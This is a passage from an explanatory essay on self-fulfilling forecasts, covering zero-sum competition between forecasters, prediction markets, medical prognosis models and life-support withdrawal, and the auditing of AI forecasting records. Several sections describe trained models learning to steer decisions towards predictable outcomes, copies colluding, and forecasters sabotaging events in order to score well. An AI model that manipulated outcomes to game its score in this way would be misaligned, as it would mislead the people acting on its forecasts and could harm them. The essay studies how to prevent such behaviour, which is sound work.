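Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. A decision maker with random preferences read the forecasts and was more likely to choose actions that looked better, but every action had some chance of being chosen.

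The models learned to predict outcomes under a logarithmic score. Hudson included each forecast's effect on the decision in the training calculation, so that ordinary training would reward steering the decision. Some models had no protection against this. Others competed with a frozen copy of themselves that made identical forecasts. A third group used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

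Without competition, the models became more accurate on the actions the decision maker took than they did with either kind of competition, because they pushed the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving at about the same time. With either kind of competition, both measures of accuracy rose, and utility kept rising and reached a higher level.

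An evaluator who scored only forecasts for the actions taken would have ranked the steering models first. Steering also reinforced itself during training, because a badly wrong forecast for an action gave the model a stronger incentive to make sure nobody took that action.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer decisions. Competition with an identical copy reduced the steering about as well as training in a world where forecasts had no influence. This is expected mathematically, because identical forecasts score the same as each other whichever action is taken. A model therefore gains nothing by changing the decision, and only the pressure towards accuracy remains. Competition between the two slightly different forecasts removed steering faster and more fully than training without influence, and left the decision maker better off. Its advantage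 over competition with an identical copy was not statistically significant.

Hudson is unsure why small differences help. The preprint suggests that the decision maker tried a wider range of actions, while the version published in 2025 suggests that the more accurate forecast gained from having its action chosen.

The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts, used more than two forecasters or trained the models on historical data first. The random choices are a more serious limitation, because the theorem's main attraction is that it works for a decision maker who never acts at random, whereas the one in the experiments occasionally tried every action. But Hudson also ran a version in which only the better half of the actions could be chosen, with no major change in the results.

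### If one forecaster knows more

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose the ministry adds a third literacy programme with a 40% chance of success, and the second forecaster, which has little data on it, forecasts 5%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 40%, the ministry funds programme one and both score zero. If it reports 51%, the ministry funds programme three. The first forecaster is then wrong by 11 points and its rival by 35, so it gains about 0.11. It therefore has an incentive to steer the ministry again, this time towards the programme its rival has the least information about.

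Believing the most favourable forecast is also risky when forecasters make honest mistakes. If one overrates a bad programme, the ministry funds it, and a better-informed rival profits from the error.

Hudson responds by using one model for both forecasters, so that neither has better information. The dropout experiment offers some support, since its two forecasts differed slightly and the model still didn't learn to steer outcomes. But small random differences within one network are much milder than those between two companies with separate data. Hudson lists unequal information as an open theoretical problem.

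### Collusion and copies

Two forecasters can't both raise their scores by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. Neither can punish the other for breaking an agreement, because an honest forecaster never expects to score below zero. Collusion becomes possible if they share an interest outside the score. In the literacy example, a defector gains 0.09 by telling the truth about programme one, so both will keep lying if funding programme two is worth more than that to each of them. With three or more forecasters, two can also collude to gain at another's expense.

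Copies of one model raise a different problem, because the theorem assumes that each forecaster treats its rival's report as fixed. A copy that expects the other to match its report will expect a score of zero for any answer. It then has no reason either to steer or to be honest, and a slight preference for one programme could decide what it reports. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) argues that one AI system can play both roles without an incentive to collude, because it doesn't remember having played the other. The lack of memory rules out agreements from one round to the next, but a model can still reason that its copy will think the same way.

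Their paper also reports the first experiments with language models in this line of work. It deals with the related problem of choosing which details a decision maker needs to see. One model proposes a short list, and a second is rewarded if adding detail changes the decision. The researchers described this game to Claude Opus 5 and asked it for tests that would help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better. Opus proposed fewer tests than it did under ordinary instructions, and Sonnet judged more accurately. In a separate experiment, they trained eight open models with such rewards. Six learned to propose fewer tests, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

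So language models can work with joint rewards. But the models' proposals could not make a program better or worse, so the experiments provide little evidence about steering. Nobody has yet shown that zero-sum scoring keeps a language model honest when it forecasts real events for someone who acts on its answers.

### Forecasters that can also act

Competition gives a forecaster more reason to make its own forecast come true and its rivals' forecasts fail, though it gains nothing from changing the world in a way that helps everyone's score equally. For example, a forecaster that gave programme one a lower chance of success than its rivals did would gain by sabotaging the programme, if it could.

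Human traders already try to influence the outcomes they bet on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines very short-term bets on an asset's price. Traders who hold such a bet buy or sell the asset itself just before the bet is settled, to move the price that determines the payment. Zero-sum scoring is therefore much better suited to an AI system that can only return forecasts than to one that can also trade, send messages or run programs.

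### Public forecasts and prediction markets

Competition can also help with the petrol forecast from the earlier sections, where the public reacts and there is no single decision maker. Suppose one forecaster publishes p, and a second reads it and submits a sealed forecast. The second does best by reporting f(p), the true probability after publication. The first forecaster's expected score is −(p − f(p))², so it does best by publishing the fixed point, 60%.

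This is the error-only score that Boeken and colleagues had to estimate from at least two comparable cases. One case is enough when a rival forecaster supplies the estimate, but the rival has to know how the public will respond. Competition still doesn't protect the bank, because the first forecaster would score equally well by publishing any of the three fixed points.

An ordinary prediction market can also end up near a fixed point. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simplified model, each trader submits a probability and is paid for its own accuracy. The market price P is the average of these probabilities, weighted by each trader's share of the capital, and only the price influences the event. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, a trader with weight w does best when

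p − f(P) = w × f′(P) × (p − ½).

This is the formula for a single steering forecaster with its influence multiplied by w. A trader with 1% of the capital has almost no effect on the outcome, so it tries to forecast accurately. If every trader has a small share of the capital, all their forecasts and the price are close to a fixed point.

The next table applies the formula to the petrol forecast, with one large trader and many tiny ones.

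| Large trader's share of capital | Its forecast | Market price | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 63.6% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| 90% | 73.6% | 72.7% | 65.1% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 68% |

When the large trader has 90% of the capital, the price is 7.6 points too high, although every small trader correctly forecasts 65.1%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that anyone who wants the true probability should then look at the small traders' forecasts instead of the price. This works only while few people do it, because otherwise those forecasts would start to influence the event.

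An AI system could become the large trader even if no single account looks large. If a company runs a thousand accounts on one model and maximises their total profit, the accounts' weights add up. If the accounts belong to separate customers, each copy of the model has little reason to steer the outcome as long as it treats the other copies' trades as fixed. But copies that expect each other to trade alike could behave as one large trader, and they would all profit, unlike under zero-sum scoring.

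Paying each trader its own score minus its rivals' average score would remove the large trader's incentive in the petrol example. But if the large trader's influence is strong enough that its weight times the response slope exceeds one half, it can gain by moving the outcome away from forecasts its rivals have already submitted.

A simpler protection is to limit how much anyone can bet. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that early research on the accuracy of these markets relied largely on platforms such as PredictIt, which capped each trader's exposure at a few thousand dollars. Those markets' good record is weak evidence about a market without caps, where one AI system could supply most of the money.

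## Checking whether an accurate forecast did harm

The safeguards so far, including competition, are meant to stop a forecaster from gaining by misreporting. But an honest forecaster with nothing to gain can still make outcomes worse, and its accuracy can improve as a result. The clearest examples come from medicine, where a forecast may determine who gets treated.

A hypothetical hospital has 100 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, 30 of whom will survive if the doctors continue life support. A model gives each patient a 5% chance of survival, so the doctors conclude that treatment is futile and stop it, and nobody survives. The model's average Brier loss is 0.05² = 0.0025. A correct forecast of 30%, with treatment continued, would have had an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is 84 times as high.

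The model could have got this score without steering. Suppose its developers trained it on records from years when doctors stopped treatment for five out of six such patients, whatever their prospects. The remaining sixth had a 30% chance of surviving with treatment, so 5% of all the patients survived, and the model learned that figure. It was an accurate estimate of how many patients survive under the hospital's usual practice, but the doctors mistook it for an estimate of how many would survive if treated.

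Erasure wouldn't correct this mistake. A counterfactual oracle, scored only on forecasts that no doctor sees, would also predict 5%, the survival rate under usual practice. Retraining would make matters worse. Once doctors no longer treat anyone, the new records contain no survivors, so the next version of the model forecasts 0%, which is a fixed point and perfectly accurate.

### Better ranking, worse outcomes

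Hospitals often judge a prognostic model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which the silent trial of the kidney model also used. Here, AUC is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a lower risk than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can harm patients while its AUC goes up. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it decides to treat only those expected to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis. But these tumours also respond better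 to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit and continues treating those who don't.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the AUC, with 100 patients in each group:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

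Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model looks better because the two groups are now easier to tell apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse than under the treatment policy that the model replaced. Against that baseline, the model in the hypothetical hospital causes five more deaths per hundred patients, because only five survived under the old practice, although 30 could have. The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. This is narrower than the usual sense because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients.

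The proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients and one treatment. Before they have the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose forecast is above some threshold. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with the better prognosis, the AUC always rises. If everyone used to get the treatment, the group that loses it is harmed. This is true however well the model ranked patients in the old data, so a good validation study does not rule out the harm.

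The treatment changes for only one of the two groups, which means that a change in AUC can be interpreted if the old policy is known:

| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
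| No one treated | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes many preventive treatments. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, those people have fewer heart attacks and become harder to distinguish from everyone else. The model's AUC then falls, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though its forecasts had helped prevent heart attacks.

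Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated patients with a range of treatment effects. The AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. They recommend using the table only to work out afterwards whether a model did harm, not to approve a new one. The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, and its result could be wrong if care changed in another way at the same time.

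### What calibration can reveal

In the radiotherapy example, the drop in survival shows up in the model's calibration but not in its AUC. The model learned from the old records that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Once these patients lose their treatment, only 20% do, so the model's forecasts for them are 20 points too high.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on data from both before and after doctors start using it, then for each group either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

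That conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome being predicted. Suppose the model had instead led doctors to stop radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, where the treatment does nothing. Survival and the model's calibration would stay the same, but patients would avoid the side effects.

Calibration also stops being useful for detecting harm once developers retrain the model. The new version predicts a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% of them survive. An evaluator who saw only the records since retraining would find good calibration and a higher AUC than before. To notice the harm, the evaluator needs the original model's forecasts and the survival rates from before its introduction.

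### Withdrawing life support

The hypothetical hospital simplifies a real worry in intensive care. *Burying our mistakes* (2020) reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Doctors often make that decision because they expect a poor outcome. If they are wrong, the patient's death still matches their forecast, which hides the mistake.

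De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, reviewed how machine learning could add to this problem. A model may learn doctors' mistaken pessimism from records that leave out treatment decisions, and its predictions and the doctors' beliefs may then reinforce each other. A model's own mistake can also start a new self-fulfilling prophecy, and a judgment that was once correct can become self-fulfilling when medicine improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates this last case with a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, nobody will notice when better machines could save them.

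*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on how often patients with some chance of recovery die this way. It covers 2,391 people admitted unresponsive to one American centre after cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 were declared brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The remaining 1,431 died with their prospects unknown. Of those, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited their treatment too.

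Based on these records alone, the true chance of recovery could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, to 86%, if all of them could. The timing of the withdrawals is somewhat concerning, because a quarter of those made for neurological reasons came within 37 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

To narrow the range, the researchers asked 38 international experts to review the 1,431 cases in groups of three or four. Each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

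| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | Every expert thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The 63.8% figure counts any case where even one expert saw a 1% chance of recovery. The experts agreed on a chance of at least 10% in only 18 cases. Their estimates may be too low, because they knew that these patients had died and had learned from hospitals where withdrawal is common. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, the experts rated their chances highly, but nobody can check the estimates for the other patients this way.

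Firmer evidence shows that how these deaths are recorded affects a model's forecasts. *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) used records of 1,254 patients from two medical centres to build two kinds of model. One counted every patient who died after withdrawal as never going to wake. The other recorded only that these patients hadn't woken by the time of withdrawal and treated what would have happened next as unknown, which statisticians call censoring. The first kind gave systematically more pessimistic forecasts for patients at higher risk of withdrawal.

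This difference doesn't prove the pessimistic model wrong. Censoring works if patients whose treatment stopped had the same prospects as otherwise similar patients whose treatment continued. If doctors noticed bad signs that were missing from the data, the censored model would be too optimistic.

Studies of traumatic brain injury have the same weakness. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, estimated how likely doctors were to withdraw life support from each patient, to compare patients who died after withdrawal with similar patients whose treatment continued. They used data on 1,392 patients from 18 American trauma centres, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). A later study from Pittsburgh matched patients in a similar way and looked at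 recovery over two years. NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* (2026) reports that it covered more than 500 people and that over a third could regain partial independence if treatment continued. Matching can account for age and recorded injuries, but not for everything a doctor sees at the bedside or a family knows about the patient.

Researchers have measured how often patients die after life support is withdrawn, how early it is withdrawn, and how these deaths change the forecasts of models trained on them. They have only estimated how many of the patients would have recovered. None of these studies measured whether giving doctors an AI forecast led to more withdrawals, so there is good reason to suspect that AI prognosis does harm in intensive care, but these studies don't show that it does.

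### When a bleak forecast is right

A bleak prognosis can also protect patients. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2022) describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after cardiac arrest. His doctors expect his quality of life to be extremely poor if he ever regains consciousness, so they and his family decide to end treatment. The paper calls this decision highly reasonable, even though nobody can ever learn whether the prognosis was right. Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication* explains that clinicians regard self-fulfilling prophecies as unavoidable because the alternative is to keep some patients alive in conditions they would never have accepted.

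Some evidence also suggests that careful prognoses are accurate when treatment continues. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had at worst a moderate disability, and 68 were severely disabled or dead. No patient with two or more unfavourable test results within 14 days had a good outcome.

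Single tests were less reliable. In the first week, 5 of 29 patients who later did well had no pupil or corneal reflexes, a standard sign of severe brain damage. By the end of the second week, only 1 of 33 such patients lacked them. A doctor who relied on this one sign in the first week could have stopped treating patients who went on to recover.

The study is small. Even if two unfavourable results wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 9% of patients who could recover, a group of 33 such patients would include no errors about one time in twenty. The researchers also had to leave out 39 patients whose treatment ended in the first four weeks. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes, which suggests that few of them would have recovered. Doctors could still end treatment after the fourth week, so the data may still include some self-fulfilling prophecies.

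The German results and the expert reviews are compatible. A bleak prognosis seems well founded when several tests agree after several days of waiting. The danger is greatest when doctors decide early or rely on a single sign, or when a model was trained on the results of such decisions.

### Forecasting under a stated treatment

The hypothetical hospital went wrong because its forecast didn't specify a treatment. A conditional forecast would have put survival at 30% if life support continues and at zero if it stops. The doctors could then have seen that the treatment works and decided whether a 30% chance of survival was worth the burdens of treatment.

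Such forecasts are much harder to produce than ordinary ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that producing them requires either large randomised trials with detailed patient records, or other data that include every factor affecting both treatment and outcome. No ethics committee would let researchers withdraw life support at random. Researchers can instead study places where law or custom discourages withdrawal, but Elmer and colleagues warn that doctors there may still treat patients less intensively if they think the case is hopeless.

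*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that an AI system should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would weaken the feedback, but it could make the system's data less representative of patients as a whole. If doctors mostly withdraw treatment from the sickest patients, a model that gives those cases little weight will overestimate the chances of very sick patients.

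### Testing the effect on patients

A trial can test whether a model helps or harms patients, even if no one knows how each patient would have fared without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to a random selection of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Randomising individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who has seen the model's forecasts for some patients may start to treat the rest differently.

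These trials have to be large. Suppose 30% of patients survive without the model, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. It would need about 1,250 patients in each group if their outcomes were independent. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If each doctor treats 50 patients and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.02, the trial needs about 2,500 in each group.

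The trial also has to measure more than survival. Counting only survival would leave out the benefit of sparing patients weeks of futile treatment, and survival in a permanent coma would count as a success. The trial should record patients' disability, their time in intensive care and, as far as possible, whether the treatment was what they would have wanted.

### Monitoring decisions as well as accuracy

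When a trial isn't feasible, a hospital can at least compare treatment and outcomes before and after it introduces a model. Other changes in care can distort the comparison, but it is better than monitoring accuracy alone. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI focuses on predictive performance after release, which wouldn't reveal that an accurate model was harming patients.

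For each decision about life support, a hospital could record the forecast, when treatment stopped and what other evidence supported the decision. In the hypothetical hospital, these records would show withdrawals of life support rising from five in six patients to all of them. The hospital could also use the records to find patients whom doctors treated despite a bleak forecast. Whether those patients survived is the most direct evidence of whether the forecast was too pessimistic.

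The hospital can also separate the forecast from the decision. The protocol for a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), requires doctors to wait 72 hours before assessing the prognosis of patients who haven't woken. The physician who makes the assessment doesn't know which trial treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about ending life support.

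A small study of a blood test for brain damage shows why decisions need monitoring. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) examined 69 patients whose doctors withdrew life support because of a poor prognosis, 39 before a hospital began processing the test locally and 30 afterwards. The share of withdrawals supported by at least two guideline criteria rose from 35.9% to 63.3%. All but one of the patients died in hospital, so the doctors' prognoses would have looked almost perfect in both periods if judged by deaths alone.

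## Reading an AI advisor's forecasting record

A client who can't run a trial like those in hospitals may have little to go on except an advisor's forecasting record. In 2026, the records of the best AI systems became roughly as good as those of the best human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the best specialised AI systems score 68.8 on the ForecastBench index, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters. Ordinary people score 62.8, and language models with no special preparation score a little over 61.

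The index is a rescaled Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives the formula as 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to an adjusted Brier score of about 0.097, and the ordinary person's 62.8 to about 0.138. The difference between 68.8 and 68.9 is less than 0.001 in adjusted Brier score.

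However, the two groups answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems keep answering new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but its objection is reasonable.

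Metaculus compares people and machines on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters scored an average of 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots in the summer 2026 tournament, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

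For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, a 20-point lead for them means the bots gave it about 57%, and a 0.26-point lead means the bots gave it about 69.8%.

Either team could still have a modest real advantage, because a p-value of 0.935 for such a small gap implies a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

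### What the tests measure

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see a recent market price for each of these. Dominus calculates that in August 2026 a system could have scored 70.9 on the market questions by copying that price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. Only a system from the company Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median forecast came close to beating it convincingly.

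ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 68.1 on these questions with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always forecasting 50%. An accurate record can therefore come largely from other people's judgment. Good Judgment describes a similar result from the *Financial Times*, which tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system did as well as the market, but its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices, which a client could have looked up for free.

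Both tests are still fairly clean evidence of predictive skill, because the forecasts have so little influence on the events. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method in detail. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and how warm March would be compared with earlier years. Each question was open to the bots for 90 minutes, and the bots and the professionals couldn't see each other's forecasts. Tesla had no reason to deliver more cars in response to a hidden tournament forecast.

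The scoring also helps because it compares two forecasts of the same event, so an event that becomes easier to predict doesn't by itself favour either team. ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty offers similar protection. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. And few people have a reason to act on one entry among hundreds when the questions are about share prices and Wikipedia statistics.

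### Why accuracy is evidence of judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, made the best-known case for judging experts by their predictions. As Harford tells it, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. They all had impressive credentials, so credentials couldn't show who understood it. Tetlock collected predictions that events could prove right or wrong, then waited for the outcomes. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that the specialists did barely better than chance. He later found a small group, the superforecasters, who did much better.

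Harford thinks the same test suits language models, which, like the experts, are good at producing plausible explanations. A model can write a persuasive case for a 20% forecast or an 80% one, but one of them will score better once the outcome is known. The model also can't have memorised an answer that nobody yet knows.

An AI advisor's good forecasting record may mainly reflect thorough research rather than good judgment, though. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people often use judgment as a substitute for research they don't have time to do. He is a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, whose system read election results in Amharic to answer one question about Ethiopia. Such research is valuable, but it helps less when there is little to look up.

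A good record in one subject also does not guarantee skill in another. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among those who most underestimated progress in AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and AI did solve one. A single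 surprise at 5% proves little, but Todd and Alexander describe a pattern of such errors.

These are limits on how far skill carries over. Influence is a different problem, because Tetlock's test depends on forecasters not affecting the outcomes. If the analysts had been able to bring about the events they predicted, his records would have measured their power as well as their understanding.

### From tournaments to clients

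People already use AI forecasters to trade with real money and to get advice. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander describes meeting a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He also asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely Americans were to halve their rate of respiratory infections by 2040. It gave an estimate of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%.

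Alexander expects businesses to consult AI forecasting systems before they start a project, and defence analysts to cite them when they argue for a new aircraft. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already publishes forecasts and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside the forecasts of human experts.

Another of Alexander's questions was about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is putting much of its money and effort into such a treaty. If its donors had seen those numbers and given up, the treaty would have become less likely and the forecasts would have looked accurate. Alexander didn't give up, because he thought the question was too different from the ones these systems had forecast well.

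A tournament record shows how well a system predicts events that its forecasts don't affect. When the same system advises a government, investors or millions of people, those who read its forecasts can change the events it predicts. The tournament record contains hardly any evidence about these cases, because the designers, with good reason, kept the forecasts hidden.

The company behind the forecaster may also have an interest in the outcome. If it trades on its forecasts and also publishes them, it can profit when readers move the price in its favor. This is possible even if the model itself isn't after anyone's money, as Alexander argues is true of AI forecasters, unlike traders in a prediction market. Nothing in Alexander's account suggests that any company has profited this way, but a client should still ask what the company owns.

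### A useful warning can ruin the record

Influence can also make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose an AI advisor warns a government of an 80% risk of flooding in a town. The government reinforces the river banks, and the risk falls to 20%. The expected Brier loss is

0.2 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.008 + 0.512 = 0.52.

An advisor that always says 50% has a loss of 0.25, whatever happens. If that answer doesn't prompt the government to act, 80 towns in every 100 flood, compared with 20 when the first advisor gives its warnings. Yet on ForecastBench's scale, before any adjustment for difficulty, the first advisor would score 28, which is worse than the 50 for the advisor that always says 50%.

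A few warnings of this kind can spoil an excellent record. Suppose an advisor makes 900 forecasts of events it can't influence, with an average loss of 0.10, and 100 successful flood warnings. Its overall loss is 0.142, or about 62 on the index. A client who saw only the total would think the advisor was about as good as an ordinary member of the public, when it is nearly as good as a superforecaster.

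An advisor can defend its warning by saying the risk was high at the time, but an advisor that exaggerates can say the same. If the risk was 20% all along and the new river banks made no difference, a warning of 80% has the same expected loss of 0.52, and the same number of towns flood. The forecasts and outcomes alone therefore can't distinguish an accurate warning that saved the town from an exaggerated one.

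In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the people repent, and God spares the city, so Jonah's prediction fails. When people can affect an event, its outcome is a clean test of the prophet only if they never hear the prophecy or do nothing about it. Even then, judging the prophet takes many predictions, and somebody has to see all of them, because a prophet who tells one audience that a war is coming and another that it isn't will be right with one of them.

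An advisor can avoid part of this problem by giving a separate forecast for each possible action. The flood advisor could have forecast an 80% chance of flooding without new river banks and a 20% chance with them. After the government built the banks, the advisor's expected loss on the 20% forecast would be 0.16, and nobody would count the warning as a mistake, but the 80% forecast would remain untested.

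### Prediction and power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the most important question about a prediction is who gains when people believe it, which checking whether it came true leaves out. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, calls many predictions "power plays in disguise" and says that most contain "veiled orders". Her main example is a technology executive who predicts that his product will transform the world. People who believe him buy it, which helps make the prediction true. She advises readers to ask what evidence supports a prediction and whether the person making it has a conflict of interest.

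Those are good questions to ask about an AI advisor. Véliz's argument is less convincing as a case against all forecasting, since an executive selling a product differs from a system that gives hundreds of probabilities and lets others score them. A borrower can also disbelieve a forecast of default and still pay a higher interest rate because the lender believes it, so Véliz is too reassuring when she says that predictions can fulfil themselves only if "we" believe them.

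Harford worries about highly accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. He also thinks a client can lose something even when the forecaster is accurate and innocent. Experts and decision makers improve their understanding by working out together what might happen, and a number from a machine doesn't replace that discussion. A ministry that stops making its own forecasts may also become worse at noticing when its advisor is wrong, which would make the advisor's influence harder to check just as that influence grows.

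### Starting with the questions nobody could influence

An auditor works from the complete log of forecasts that the client should have kept. Before seeing any scores, the auditor sorts the questions by how much readers could have affected the event each question asked about. Sorting afterwards would make it too easy to attribute every failed forecast to a successful warning.

The low-influence questions give the best measure of predictive skill. In each subject, the auditor compares the advisor's score on these questions with the score of a free alternative, such as a market price or last year's average. If a company tests fifty versions of a system and advertises the best score, part of that score is luck. Metaculus avoids this by using one set of questions to choose its team of bots and another to compare the team with professional forecasters.

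Suppose the advisor's average loss is 0.18 on low-influence questions and 0.10 on high-influence ones. Its forecasts may be fulfilling themselves, the high-influence questions may be easier, or the advisor may have more information about them, for example because a ministry has shown it the budget. A rival forecaster that nobody reads can help to separate these explanations. If the rival's loss also falls by 0.08, the high-influence questions are probably easier, although the advisor's forecasts could also have caused the fall by pushing all the events towards one predictable outcome. If the rival's loss is no lower on the high-influence questions, influence and inside knowledge both remain possible.

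A worse score on high-influence questions is just as ambiguous. The advisor may have given useful warnings, or it may be bad at predicting how people will respond.

### Comparing sealed and published forecasts

The auditor next compares published forecasts with sealed ones, which nobody read before the event. This comparison is reliable only if the sealed forecasts were chosen at random, because otherwise the two sets of questions may differ.

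If the published forecasts score better, publication probably made the outcomes match the forecasts more closely or made them easier to predict. That doesn't show that the advisor intended it, since an honest forecast can have the same effect. If the published forecasts score worse, readers may have acted on warnings and prevented the events. The auditor can check by looking at how often the events happened. In the flood example, about 80% of towns with sealed forecasts would flood and about 20% of those with published ones. If the advisor had merely exaggerated, the figure would be about 20% in both groups. (Few governments should seal a flood warning, so this check suits less dangerous events.)

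Equal scores in sealed and published cases don't rule out influence either. Suppose publishing a forecast raises the chance of a bank failure from 25% to 75%. An advisor that forecasts both probabilities correctly has the same expected loss, 0.1875, in sealed and published cases.

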